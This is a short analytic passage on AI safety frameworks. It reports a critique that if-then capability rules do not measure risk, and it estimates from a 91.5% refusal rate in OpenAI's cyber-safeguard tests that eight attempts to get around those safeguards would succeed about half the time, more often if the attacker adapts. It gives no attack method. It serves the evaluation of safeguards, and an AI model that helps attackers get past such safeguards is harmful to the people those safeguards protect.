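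Murray and colleagues object that if-then rules never measure risk, so a developer can't show how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. This is a serious weakness once a model has passed the tests for dangerous capabilities, because the case for releasing it then depends on the safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind could still rely partly on Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures on such tests, but OpenAI could not do so with Astra.

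Tests of safeguards have idealizations of their own. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. If an attacker made eight such attempts, and each had the same independent chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.915^8 \approx 51\%$$

OpenAI treats suspicious accounts more strictly, which should make later attempts harder, but an attacker who learns from each refusal would do better than the 91.5% figure. That figure doesn't show which effect is larger.
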